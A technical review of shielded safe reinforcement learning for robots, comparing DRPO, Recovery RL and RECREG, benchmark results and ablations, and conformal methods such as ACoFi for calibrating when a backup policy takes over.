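The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, cable-driven arms. The robot had to use overhead camera images to bring the tip of an arm within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Recovery RL's ratio was three times that of the next best method, but the test had only three runs per method and compared it with only two others, one of which did not account for safety.

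In most of the simulated tasks where violations occurred, the backup policy was usually already in control when they happened. It was in control for at least 95% of violations in the basic block task and at least 83% in the maze with position data. On the physical robot, it was never in control when a violation happened, so the critic had failed to detect the danger every time.

In an ablation on the basic block task, the robot rarely completed the task without relabelling. Removing the pretraining also seriously harmed performance, while freezing the critic and the backup policy after pretraining did much less harm. Pretraining on 1,000 of the 20,000 transitions was enough for good performance.

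The relabelling result fits the cart example. The red block stands among blocks that the robot must not topple, so the main policy has to approach danger to succeed. If it never learns what its rejected proposals lead to, it can keep making them while the backup policy keeps moving the gripper away.

### Why relabelling may not be enough

Goodall and Belardinelli object that relabelling does not stop the main policy from repeatedly proposing unsafe actions. Early in training, a shield can mistakenly let unsafe actions through, and some of them earn a high reward. The main policy may then get stuck proposing these actions after the shield has learned to block them. Goodall and Belardinelli say this has happened in robotics environments, and that treating overrides as part of the environment does not solve the problem.

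They do not explain why, but old data are one plausible reason. Suppose the push was worth 66 when the shield let it through and is worth 58 now that the shield brakes instead. If the critic learns from both, it will still rate the push above coasting, which is worth 59, as long as more than one in eight of the stored pushes are old. Recovery RL's buffer holds up to a million transitions in most tasks, so old ones can stay for a long time.

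Even so, relabelling weakens the habit, since each new override lowers the estimate for the push. Storing only the executed action does not lower that estimate, and the ablation shows how much harm this can do. The objection is stronger when the backup policy already takes the best safe action, because relabelling then produces a tie that more data will not break.

### Giving rejected actions a value of zero

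RECREG, Goodall and Belardinelli's own method, instead sets the value of every rejected action to zero. They call the update rule a safety-aware Bellman operator:

New Q(s,a) = E[r + γ·max Q(s′,a′)] if the shield permits a in state s

New Q(s,a) = 0 if the shield rejects it

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. For permitted actions, this is ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the return from taking the best action at every later step. After an override, the algorithm moves the rejected action's value towards zero and updates the executed action's value using the reward and next state that followed.

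Like DRPO's reachability equation, this update is a contraction, so it has exactly one solution. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that this solution is the Q-function of the best policy that chooses only permitted actions.

They also prove that the learned values converge to this solution with probability one while the backup policy is still learning. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions, where a table can hold every value. It assumes that the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace and that any unacceptable risk shows up within a fixed number of steps.

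When the method must learn the risks from experience, the proof also assumes that training tries every action in every state infinitely often. This assumption is hard to satisfy with a shield, whose purpose is to prevent some of those trials. If the shield wrongly rejects a safe action, the system may never execute it and so never collect the evidence that it is safe, while the zero trains the main policy to stop proposing it. This problem does not arise when the environment's transition probabilities are known in advance, which is one of the settings that RECREG covers.

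### Why rewards must not be negative

Giving rejected actions a value of zero discourages them only if no permitted action can be worth less than zero, so the proof assumes that rewards are never negative. Many robot tasks break this assumption. In Recovery RL's block tasks, for example, the reward is −1 at every step until the gripper lifts the block. If that takes 40 more steps, the discounted return is about −33 with γ = 0.99, so a rejected action would have a much higher value than any safe one.

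The error would also spread to earlier states. The update takes the maximum over next actions, so any state with a rejected action would appear to be worth at least zero. The main policy would then learn to seek out states where the shield would reject an action.

In the block tasks, adding 1 to every reward solves the problem. The robot then gets 0 at each step and 1 for lifting the block, and discounting still favours lifting it early. This is riskier in the navigation tasks, where the reward is the negative distance to the goal and the episode ends on arrival. If the added constant is large enough, the agent could earn more by hovering just outside the goal than by reaching it. A more general solution is to give rejected actions the lowest possible return, which is −100 for a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99.

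One of Goodall and Belardinelli's test environments is a media-streaming task with average returns of around −21. Their theorem does not cover this task unless they shift the rewards first.

When rewards are sparse, safe actions may also have a value of zero until the agent first succeeds, so their values don't distinguish them from rejected actions. The proof breaks such ties by choosing any safe action, and an implementation would have to do this explicitly.

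### A benchmark of the learning rules

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared four of the five rules, all except the zero value. They call relabelling "naive" learning, which can be confusing. Their two simulated tasks were balancing an inverted pendulum and holding a quadrotor steady in a vertical plane despite disturbances.

The safety check in these experiments uses a precomputed set of states, not a learned model. A known controller can keep the system inside this set under any disturbance within fixed bounds. An action passes only if every possible next state is in the set. As a result, none of the shielded runs had a violation, and the learning rules affected only performance.

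They tested three ways to enforce the check:

- **Replacement** executes a different action, either a random safe one or one from the known controller.
- **Projection** executes the safe action nearest to the proposal.
- **Masking** lets the policy choose only among safe actions in the first place.

The table gives the results for the quadrotor after training, with random safe actions replacing the overridden ones. The first number is the mean reward, where values nearer zero are better, and the percentage is the share of steps with an override. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns from actions that its current policy has just chosen. Soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3 can also learn from older data or from another policy's actions. Both DRPO and Recovery RL use SAC.

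| Algorithm | Executed action | Relabelled | Relabelled with penalty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.43, 86% | −0.39, 23% | −0.28, 10% | −0.36, 41% |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.42, 82% | −0.13, 2% | −0.11, 0% | −0.38, 32% |
| TD3 | −0.18, 7% | −0.19, 12% | −0.21, 13% | −0.21, 6% |
| SAC | −0.15, 5% | −0.15, 5% | −0.15, 5% | −0.16, 5% |

The choice of rule greatly affected PPO but made little difference to the other algorithms. Deep Q-learning, the fifth algorithm, scored between −0.05 and −0.07 under every rule. PPO does badly when trained on executed actions because its update assumes that its own policy chose them, although that policy might almost never have done so. Krasowski and colleagues recommend relabelling with a penalty where possible, and using executed actions only with algorithms that can learn from another policy's data. They warn that the penalty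 might need careful tuning or fail in other environments.

The results for SAC seem to contradict the Recovery RL ablation, which also used SAC and found relabelling essential, but the difference is probably due to the task. The quadrotor gets the most reward by hovering at its target, well inside the safe set, so a competent policy has little reason to propose anything unsafe. The gripper has to work right next to the blocks it must not topple. Random replacements may also help, since they give the critic data on a wide range of safe actions, whereas a backup policy keeps retreating. DRPO's cart resembles the gripper in both respects, so the quadrotor results are probably too optimistic a guide to it.

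Replacing the action with the known controller's is closer to what a shield policy does. With this replacement, using a penalty as well as relabelling improved SAC's reward from −0.21 to −0.17 and cut its overrides from 17% of steps to 4%. For PPO with discrete actions, the reward improved from −0.34 to −0.19 and overrides fell from 41% to 1%. PPO with continuous actions also had fewer overrides, but its reward was slightly worse.

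Replacement did better than projection or masking, on average across the five algorithms, when all three used relabelled data. Projection often left the quadrotor at the edge of the safe set, where few safe actions remained for the next step. With SAC, projection intervened in about half of all steps, compared with 5% for random replacement. DRPO's line search has a similar weakness.

### Does training under a shield reduce final performance?

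Krasowski and colleagues also trained each algorithm without a shield. On the quadrotor, unshielded TD3, SAC and PPO with continuous actions scored between −0.86 and −0.90, with violation rates of 94% to 96%. The shielded versions did far better, but the unshielded ones had failed to learn the task, so comparing them reveals little about how much a shield reduces performance.

PPO with discrete actions gives a more useful comparison, because it learned to fly safely without a shield and scored −0.11. With a shield, it scored −0.11 again when it learned from penalised proposals, but −0.42 when it learned from executed actions. The shield itself therefore had no measurable effect on the score here, and the drop came from learning from executed actions. This is one algorithm on one simple task, and Krasowski and colleagues say more theory is needed on whether shielded training converges to an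 optimal policy.

Goodall and Belardinelli's 2026 theorem provides some of that theory for small, finite problems. If training converges to the best policy among those that use only permitted actions, any remaining loss comes from the actions that the shield forbids. The designer loses nothing they wanted if the shield forbids only actions they would never accept, but an overcautious shield causes a loss that no learning rule can recover.

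They argue that Recovery RL tends to be overcautious in this way because its critic predicts what the combined system will do, including the main policy's future mistakes. RECREG's critic, like DRPO's, assumes that the backup policy takes over after the proposed action. The shield can therefore permit more actions as the backup policy improves.

### How DRPO largely avoids the problem

DRPO does not need any of these rules for most of its training data, which come from imagined runs without overrides. In those runs, the reward and next state result from the proposed action. In the cart example, the critic could replace its guess of 62 with an estimate based on what the dynamics models predict after a firm push.

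That estimate might still be higher than the one for coasting, since a dangerous push can earn a lot of reward before anything goes wrong. DRPO relies on the risk term in the main policy's loss to discourage the push, and this fails if the cap on λ is too low.

The imagined runs also depend on predictions for actions that the real system rarely executes. The better the shield works, the fewer real examples the dynamics models have of what happens after a dangerous push. The models may then disagree more, which raises the quantile and discourages the push, but they can also make the same error.

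The reward critic also learns to predict rewards as if there were no overrides. It may predict that the cart will drive to the end of the track and collect 0.81 per step there, although the shield would keep braking it before it got there. The main policy can therefore overvalue plans that the shield will interrupt. Relabelling avoids this error because it records the reward the system received with the shield in place.

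The version of RECREG for large problems also trains its main policy on imagined runs without overrides. According to Goodall and Belardinelli, this training maximises reward alone, without assigning rejected actions a value of zero or adding a risk term like DRPO's. Their convergence theorem therefore does not apply to this version, and its training does less than DRPO's to discourage the main policy from proposing actions that the shield will reject.

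## What the DRPO experiments showed

In all four simulated tasks, DRPO had fewer constraint violations during training than any of the seven methods Yu and colleagues compared it with. Its final policies almost never broke the constraints and earned about as much reward as those from the other methods. It is much less clear how much of this comes from the shield policy, and whether training that policy on a quantile helps at all.

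### Tasks, baselines and measures

The first task is Cartpole-Move, where the reward grows as the cart nears the end of the track. In the second, a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane must follow a circle while keeping its height between 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Following the circle exactly would break the height limits, so reward and safety conflict here too.

The other two tasks, CarGoal and PointGoal, come from Safety Gym, a navigation benchmark. A robot earns reward for getting closer to a goal and has to stay out of five hazards, whose layout changes with every episode and every goal reached. The robot senses the hazards only through lidar, so DRPO has to learn the constraint function h as well as the dynamics. The point robot has one actuator for turning and one for driving. The car is harder to control because it has to coordinate its two wheels both to turn and to drive, as *Controlling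 Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) explains.

Yu and colleagues chose these baselines:

| Method | How it handles safety | Learns a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) | limits the average cost and keeps each policy update small | no |
| PPO-Lagrangian | adds a cost penalty with an adjustable multiplier to PPO | no |
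| SAC-Lagrangian | adds the same kind of penalty to soft actor-critic | no |
| Conservative Safety Critic | deliberately overestimates the probability of failure and constrains the policy with it | no |
| Reachable Actor-Critic (RAC) | constrains a single policy by its expected reachability certificate | no |
| Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO) | ignores safety | yes |
| Safe MBPO | heavily penalises imagined runs that become unsafe | yes |

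Each method ran five times per task with different random seeds. Two measures, the return per episode and the number of violations per episode, describe how good the policy is at a given point in training. For the per-episode violation count, an episode continues after a violation. The third measure is the total number of violations since training began.

Yu and colleagues treat the third measure as the main criterion because DRPO is meant for robots that learn in the real world. Suppose two methods both end with a policy that never crashes, but one crashed 20 times during training and the other 400 times. The first two measures would rate the final policies as equally safe, although the second method required twenty times as many repairs.

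In the main experiments, a training episode ends at its first violation, so this total counts crashes but doesn't measure how severe each violation was. It also depends on how early in an episode the crashes happen. A policy that crashes every 20 steps can crash 50 times in the 1,000 steps that a policy that avoids crashing spends on one episode. The total also includes any crashes from an initial phase of random actions.

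### Fewer crashes and slightly less reward

DRPO had the fewest total crashes on every task. The other two model-based methods also crashed less than the model-free ones, even though one of them, MBPO, ignores safety. This is probably because model-based methods learn mostly from data generated by their learned models, so they need less real experience to become competent. Part of DRPO's lead over the five model-free methods is therefore not due to its certificate or shield.

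The comparison with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian is especially lopsided. Both collect 4,000 steps before each update, so if they trained for as many steps as DRPO, they made only about 12 updates on the cart, 9 on the quadrotor and 25 on each navigation task. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) later found that CPO needed far more steps to converge than methods based on soft actor-critic on similar navigation tasks. Safe MBPO is the most informative baseline because, like DRPO, it learns a model and tries to avoid violations.

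DRPO's final policies had almost no violations on any task, and on three of the four tasks DRPO reached zero violations per episode before the other methods. The exception was Cartpole-Move, where Yu and colleagues suggest that modelling uncertainty matters little because the cart's dynamics are so simple. They add that the system is unstable and its most rewarding states are also its riskiest, so a small error in the action can cause a violation.

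Removing the DRC on the cart task would have been an easy test of the first half of this explanation, but the ablations used other tasks. The line search may also be partly responsible, because its thin safety margin matters most in a task where the best position is right beside the limit. That would fit with DRPO having the fewest violations on this task during training, which uses the hard switch.

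DRPO's return was sometimes slightly lower than that of other methods. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the shield policy's caution and the coarse line search, and they consider the loss acceptable. This seems right for a physical robot, as long as the loss is as small as it looks. They present the results as curves, without a table of final values, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences.

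### Removing the DRC, the shield or both

On the quadrotor and CarGoal, Yu and colleagues compared the full algorithm with three reduced versions:

| Version | DRC | Shield policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | no | no | already strong, but the most training violations |
| Uncertainty only | yes | no | fewer training violations, but occasional violations in evaluation |
| Shield only | no | yes | fewer training violations than vanilla |
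| Full DRPO | yes | yes | fewest training violations, with a small loss of return |

The comparison of the four versions is the best evidence in the paper that the shield policy is useful, because all four learn a model and train on imagined data. Yu and colleagues attribute the occasional violations without a shield to the cap on the multiplier λ.

However, removing the shield changes which actions the robot executes, and so changes the real data from which the dynamics models learn. Fewer violations with the shield could therefore come from its overrides or from better data near the edge of the feasible set, and the table does not separate the two. It is also unclear from the description whether the version without a shield still constrains the main policy by the shield policy's certificate or uses the main policy's own.

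Removing the DRC takes away both the learned distribution and the pessimistic quantile. Learning a distribution might help a critic even if the algorithm used only the mean. A fairer test of the quantile would keep the Gaussian critic and set Φ⁻¹(β), the number of standard deviations added to the mean, to zero.

### Varying the quantile with the shield off

The second ablation comes close to that test. On CarGoal, Yu and colleagues varied Φ⁻¹(β) from −1 to 3. The value −1 is deliberately optimistic. It corresponds to a β of about 0.16, so an action can be accepted even when 84% of its predicted futures contain a violation. They turned the shield off, let episodes continue after a violation to make the task harder, and counted unsafe episodes instead of individual violations.

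Higher values led to fewer unsafe episodes during training, and the final policy tended towards complete safety even without a shield. The return hardly changed. Yu and colleagues attribute this to σ shrinking as the model becomes more accurate. That is plausible, but a plot of σ during training would have settled it. Alternatively, a careful robot may lose little reward on CarGoal because it can usually drive around the hazards.

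They conclude that a value of 2 is enough for their tasks, but they used 1 in their main experiments on CarGoal and PointGoal without explaining why. The result also suggests that the shield may be unnecessary on CarGoal, since a stricter quantile in the main policy's loss may achieve much the same thing. Comparing a shielded agent at 1 with an unshielded agent at 3, under the same rules for ending episodes, would test this.

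With the shield off, the quantile affected behaviour only through the main policy's loss. The experiment therefore shows that a pessimistic constraint makes the main policy safer. It does not test how β affects overrides, or whether a shield policy trained on a high quantile recovers better than one trained on the mean. None of the three ablations changes the shield policy's training objective alone.

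### Whose certificate constrains the main policy

DRPO constrains the main policy by the shield policy's certificate. The third ablation, again on CarGoal, uses the main policy's own certificate instead. Both versions were about equally safe, but the shield policy's certificate led to a higher return. This supports the argument that a competent backup gives the main policy more room to explore.

The alternative version still needed a backup, so Yu and colleagues made one by taking a few gradient steps that lowered the risk predicted for the main policy. The two versions therefore differ in their backup as well as their constraint. A better backup alone might raise the return, for example by bringing the car back to a useful position sooner. Yu and colleagues do not measure the size of either feasible set, which would have tested the explanation directly.

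### What is missing

None of the seven baselines has a second policy that can take over, so the main comparison can show that DRPO works well as a whole, but not that its backup is better than another kind. The obvious rival is Recovery RL, which Yu and colleagues left out because it needs recorded data for pretraining. That is a fair reason, since such data would give Recovery RL a head start. But they could have given both methods the same data, or pretrained Recovery RL on the 1,000 to 5,000 random steps that DRPO collects anyway. Recovery RL might have done badly with so few examples of danger, but even that result would have been informative.

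Five seeds are enough to detect large differences but not small ones. In *CRAX*, a fast benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found that the half-width of the 95% confidence interval around a final score fell from about 90% of the mean with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. These figures come from other algorithms and tasks, but if the intervals here are even roughly as wide, a "slightly lower" return could easily be noise. A large gap in the number of crashes is more likely to be real.

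Tuning can affect results even more than random seeds do. On one CRAX task, lowering one general PPO setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting them ahead of a method that had beaten them. Yu and colleagues gave the off-policy methods the same network sizes and numbers of updates per step. This removes one source of unfairness, but those settings may still suit some methods better than others.

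The experiments did not include a physical robot, which the paper leaves to future work. The paper also does not report how often the shield policy overrode the main policy, so the near-zero violations could mean either that the main policy learned to be safe or that it still needed constant correction. The good returns make constant correction unlikely, but the line search may still have made frequent small corrections.

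The experiments give good evidence that the complete system crashes less than these baselines in simulation, and fairly good evidence that both the DRC and the shield contribute. The evidence for using the quantile as the shield policy's training objective is weak.

### What an evaluator should ask for

Anyone assessing a shield policy, whether DRPO's or another, should ask for these results:

| Result | Why it matters | In the DRPO paper? |
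|---|---|---|
| Violations in training, including random and pretraining phases | this is the damage a real robot would suffer | yes, as curves |
| Violations in deployment, with the number of test episodes | a count of zero means little without it | yes, but without the number of episodes |
| Override rate, over time and after training | shows whether the main policy has learned to be safe | no |
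| Return and violations after switching the shield off | shows how far the main policy depends on it | no |
| Results under changed dynamics | a real machine never matches its training conditions exactly | no |
| Spread across separately trained shield policies | one good shield may be luck | only partly |

The number of test episodes matters because rare crashes are easy to miss. If a policy has no violations in 10 independent episodes, its true violation rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 episodes without a violation.

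The first ablation trained the main policy without a shield, which is different from training with a shield and then switching it off. A policy trained without a shield has to learn caution from its own crashes, whereas one trained with a shield may never have needed to. Only switching the shield off after training can reveal this. The evaluator should also report the return, because a policy that crashes early stops collecting reward.

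Yu and colleagues retrain the main policy, the shield policy and the model together for each of their five seeds, so a bad run could be due to any of the three. A clearer design is to train several shield policies and run several main policies with each. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues did this for their cart and found that most of the variation came from the shield. The override rate also needs to appear next to the return, because a shield could prevent every safety violation by never letting the robot leave its starting position.

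Training counts also depend on what happens when a safety check fails. In *Learning Safe, Optimal, Real-Time Flight Interaction with Deep Confidence-enhanced Reachability Guarantee* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a simulated drone to fly through a moving gate and used almost the same three measures as the DRPO paper. Over the last 100 of 300 episodes, the cumulative number of collisions averaged about 69, against 92 for the best alternative. But when their method predicts a possible collision, it ends the episode and gives the agent a penalty. A real drone can't end the episode in mid-air, so it would still need a backup policy to avoid at least some of those collisions.

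### Results since 2022

No one appears to have independently replicated DRPO, so its reputation for safety still rests on the original experiments. Later papers cite it but tend to use related methods as baselines. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced RESPO, cites DRPO. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (2023) used RAC, the older single-policy method, as its reachability baseline.

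Research on the navigation tasks has mostly moved to Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, and to a more lenient safety target. The usual limit is an average cost of 25 per episode, or 25 steps in violation if each adds 1. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, 2026) used this limit with six seeds on ten tasks. Its method had the highest average return on both the car and point versions of the Goal task, ahead of RESPO and four other safe learning methods. On the car version, its cost settled close to the limit. A robot with that cost enters hazards in a typical episode, which falls short of DRPO's stricter standard, so the two sets of results can't be ranked against each other.

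One of their ablations bears on DRPO's choice of risk measure. On the car task, replacing the reachability prediction with the usual sum of discounted costs lowered the return and increased the violations. The reachability prediction differs from DRPO's in that it estimates how likely and how soon the first violation is, rather than how large the worst one will be. Still, the result gives some support for using something other than summed costs when a robot has to avoid obstacles.

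Even the lenient limit is not easy to meet. Neither of the two methods in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) met it on PointGoal after a million steps, about ten times DRPO's training budget. In the largest recent benchmark, Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe methods for 500 million steps each and found that none was best across all tasks. A Lagrangian version of PPO met every limit on the two harder levels but earned little reward. They did not test any model-based methods, which would be the most relevant comparison for DRPO.

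Oh and colleagues' work is the closest thing to an outside test of DRPO's switch. They trained a safety critic and a fallback policy in advance in a simulator, then used both as safeguards while a new policy learned the car's Goal and Circle tasks. Their Goal layout was simpler than DRPO's, with a fixed goal and four fixed pillars. A switch that relied on the learned critic, as DRPO's does, had some training violations, but fewer than CPO or plain soft actor-critic. When they instead simulated the fallback policy before each action to check that the car could come to a stop, none of the five runs had a violation. Both versions matched or exceeded the baselines' final return. These results support using a learned backup but suggest that the learned critic is the weaker part.

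The DRPO paper ended by asking whether a safe starting policy and a well-calibrated model could make learning provably safe. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), two of whom co-wrote that paper, take up the question in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*. They point out that DRPO's feasible set grows as its model improves, but that nobody had worked out how large it could become. Their algorithm replaces the quantile with the set of all next states that are still possible, and it permits an action only if all of them are safe. It then uses the new data to rule out more possibilities and repeats.

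The algorithm explored three small control tasks without any violations. In the simplest task, it found every safe combination of state and action after eight rounds. On a pendulum, it found only 52% of the safe combinations. The algorithm needs an assumed limit on how abruptly the dynamics can change between similar situations. In the simplest task, the true limit is 1.73. The algorithm still found every safe combination with an assumed limit of 1.90, but found about 1% of them with 2.00. The tasks are deterministic and divided into coarse grids, with 1,271 states in the simplest one, so the method is far from ready for use on a robot with lidar.

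*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, presented at ICML 2026, describes a method that works with continuous states. The method samples a finite number of possible dynamics models and requires the policy to satisfy the constraints in all of them. Under certain conditions, this guarantees safety throughout learning with high probability. Like DRPO, the method accounts for possible errors in the model, but it doesn't assume that the resulting risks follow a bell curve.

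## How the switch goes wrong and how to calibrate it

The switch can fail by letting a dangerous action through or by overriding a harmless one. The first error usually shows up as a violation, but the second leaves almost no evidence because the system never executes the rejected action. Tuning a shield only by counting violations therefore tends to make it too cautious.

### Six failures and their signs

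| Failure | Sign in the logs | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The critic is wrong where it has little data | violations in rarely visited states, with no override beforehand | collect data there, or treat such states as risky |
| The predicted spread is too narrow | real outcomes exceed the β-quantile more often than 1 − β, even in familiar states | add a margin based on measured errors |
| The switch is late | the shield policy is already in control when violations happen, and earlier takeovers prevent them | lower the threshold |
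| The shield policy is weak in the states where it takes over | the same, but earlier takeovers do not help | train the shield policy in those states |
| The dynamics have changed | prediction errors rise everywhere at once | adapt the margin, or retrain |
| The task stalls | overrides at nearly every step, few violations and little reward | loosen the margin, or improve the critic |

The critic's weak spots depend on how its training data is collected. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a robot whose safety critic is trained only on the safety policy's actions. Those actions may never include grasping the bag the robot is supposed to handle, so the critic has hardly any data on the task actions it must later evaluate. DRPO mostly avoids this problem by training its critic on imagined runs of the main policy.

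Comparing each prediction with what happens one step later is an easy way to notice changed dynamics. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) plots such a comparison for a critic that relies on a fixed dynamics model. On its scale, where higher values are safer, the prediction at one point dropped to about 0.5 while the real value stayed close to 1. That error would cause only a needless override, but an equal error in the other direction would make a dangerous state look safe.

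A late switch and a weak shield policy look the same in a log. Repeating the test with earlier switches can tell them apart, as it did for the pretrained safety policies on the cart.

### A learned quantile is not a measured error rate

With β = 0.977, DRPO's check allows a violation in 2.3% of the futures predicted by the critic's Gaussian. Measuring the real rate would require letting the shield policy take over after each proposal in a sample and counting how often the worst h exceeded the predicted quantile. If that happened after 90 of 1,000 proposals, the predicted 97.7% quantile would actually be a 91% quantile.

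Yu and colleagues argue that the quantile covers the true value with high probability as long as the Gaussian's mean is close to it. How close it has to be depends on σ. If the critic predicts a mean of −0.05 with σ = 0.01 and the true value is 0.01, the mean is off by 0.06, which is six standard deviations. The action passes at every β in their experiments. Since σ shrinks during training, the quantile stays reliable only if the error in the mean shrinks at least as fast.

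DRPO's low crash counts don't establish that its risk estimates are accurate. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (2026) cites earlier findings that distributional critics can improve performance even when their distributions are inaccurate. It adds that the usual remedies, such as ensembles, are designed to work around unreliable distributions and don't check state by state whether a trained model's risk estimates are accurate. Replacing the Gaussian with a set of learned quantiles would still leave estimates that need checking. According to *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Bellman update does not exactly preserve a finite set of quantiles, which can bias the spread.

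Several separately trained critics can agree on a prediction and still be wrong, because they can share the same error. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) measured such agreement on nine tasks in which policies learn from recorded data. On one swimming task, the critics ranked actions almost identically (a correlation of 0.99), yet the resulting policy had a cost of 58.9 against a limit of 20. On the task with the weakest agreement (0.79), the policy stayed within its limit.

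The discount adds an error that does not show up in any estimate of spread. *FAITH* (2026) trains its critic with the same kind of discounted safety equation, so it describes a score of zero or below as a practical estimate rather than a formal certificate.

### Setting a margin from observed errors

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets a margin from a predictor's past errors. The basic version needs a calibration set of cases not used in training. For each case, Q is the risk score that the critic predicted, and y is the worst value that followed when the shield policy took over. The error is max{y − Q, 0}, so only underestimates of risk count.

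Suppose the designer has 99 cases and tolerates a miss rate of 5%. The designer sorts the errors and takes the 95th smallest. If that error is 0.07, the switch overrides whenever Q + 0.07 is above zero.

The 95th is chosen because, if a new case is of the same kind as the old ones, its error has a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th smallest old error. The new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all the errors, and it exceeds the 95th smallest old one only if it lands in one of the last five places. This doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve or the critic to be accurate, though a poor critic leads to a larger margin.

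The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets and over states. With only 99 cases, the coverage from one particular set could easily be anywhere from 90% to 98%. The margin could also fail half the time in some rare kind of state and still meet the target overall.

### Why trajectories break the assumption

The ranking argument requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would leave their joint probabilities unchanged. Consecutive steps of a trajectory are not exchangeable. If the cart reaches a slippery stretch of track, the errors on the next ten steps will probably all be large, so 1,000 steps from one episode may provide little more information than a few independent cases.

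Increasing the margin also changes the data. The shield policy takes over earlier and the cart visits different states, so errors measured in the old states may be a poor guide to errors in the new ones. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out that conformal guarantees hold for a fixed policy and are lost if the prediction sets are used to choose the policy. They also warn against estimating the risk of many candidates and picking the least cautious one that looks safe, because this tends to select candidates whose risk was underestimated. The same warning applies to trying several values of β and keeping the one with the highest reward.

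Their own solution starts from a policy known to be safe. It limits how much more likely the new policy can make any action than the safe policy does, and uses the safe policy's recorded violations to choose the limit. This gives a guarantee with finite data. However, the experiments were on tasks such as medical question answering and molecule design, and DRPO has no safe policy to start from.

Another approach treats each whole episode as one case, since episodes with independent starting states are exchangeable. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) calibrates a failure alarm for robots this way, using only successful episodes. This guarantees that a new successful episode will probably not trigger the alarm. It limits false alarms but not missed failures, which matter more for a shield.

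In DRPO, the main policy usually regains control after one step, so normal operation does not reveal the true value y. A team can instead let the shield policy keep running from sampled states in a simulator, or compare each score with the critic's updated prediction one step later.

### Adaptive Conformal Filtering

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses the one-step comparison. Its method, Adaptive Conformal Filtering (ACoFi), changes the margin during deployment but not the critic or either policy. The paper treats positive values as safe, so the signs below are reversed to match DRPO's.

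At each step, the filter does the following:

1. **Score the last prediction.** The new state gives a target for the previous step, R = (1 − γ)·h + γ·max{h, V(next)}, where V(next) is the critic's score for the new state if the backup policy acts. The error is S = max{R − Q, 0}, or how much worse the situation looks now than the critic predicted.
2. **Update the miscoverage rate.** Let e be 1 if S exceeded the margin q in force at the time, and 0 otherwise. The working rate α_t then changes by λ·(α − e), where α is the designer's target rate and λ is a step size.
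3. **Update the margin.** The new q is the (1 − α_t)-quantile of all the errors so far.
4. **Test the next proposal.** The main policy's action goes ahead only if Q + q ≤ (1 − γ)·h − γ·ε, where ε is a small fixed margin. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

In one experiment, the target rate was 0.2 and λ was 0.05, so each error lowered the working rate by 0.04 and each step without an error raised it by 0.01. One error in every five steps therefore left the working rate unchanged.

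Suppose the cart is at h = −0.10, with γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and a current margin of 0.04. The main policy's proposed action scores −0.06. The left side of the test is −0.02 and the right side is about −0.011, so the action goes ahead. The next state scores −0.01, which gives a target of about −0.011. The error is 0.049, which is more than the margin. The working rate drops from 0.20 to 0.16, and the margin moves up to the 84% quantile of past errors, say 0.06. If the main policy proposed the same action again, the left side would be 0 and the backup policy would take over.

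After enough errors in a row, the working rate falls so low that the filter sets the margin to infinity, and the backup policy acts no matter what action is proposed. If a long run of good predictions raises the rate above 1, the margin becomes zero.

The (1 − γ)·h term also partly corrects the discounting problem. In the earlier example, an action scored −0.00505 and passed one step before a violation. ACoFi would override it even with no margins, because its threshold is 0.01 × (−1) = −0.01. The correction covers only one step of discounting, so a violation further ahead can still score as safe.

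### What the theorem bounds

Huriot and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the critic's score for the next state exceeds the filter's computed bound on at most a fraction α of steps. This holds even if the dynamics change, because each error makes the next one less likely. How soon the guarantee becomes useful depends on λ. With the settings above and a starting rate of 0.2, the measured error rate is within 1.7 percentage points of the target after 1,000 steps, but after 50 steps it could still be off by 34 points.

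The theorem bounds errors, not collisions. An error is a disagreement between the critic's prediction and its own prediction one step later, so if the critic rates a glass door as open space at both steps, there is no error until the robot hits the door. The theorem also doesn't show that the backup policy can save the system, as Huriot and colleagues acknowledge.

They also conclude that at least a fraction 1 − α of the main policy's steps will meet the safety condition. This does not follow, because the theorem's error rate covers all steps, including those under the backup policy. If the main policy takes half the steps and all the errors occur on them, a 20% target allows errors on 40% of the main policy's steps.

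### Results on CarGoal

Huriot and colleagues tested ACoFi on a version of CarGoal in which the car receives camera images instead of lidar readings. The critic and backup policy learned from 2,000 recorded trajectories of an unsafe main policy. Each number in the table is an average over 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

| Switch | Unsafe steps | Steps under the backup policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
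| None | 287 | 0 | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.5 | 54 | 438 | 1.0 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.4 | 44 | 416 | 1.3 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.3 | 40 | 420 | 0.9 |
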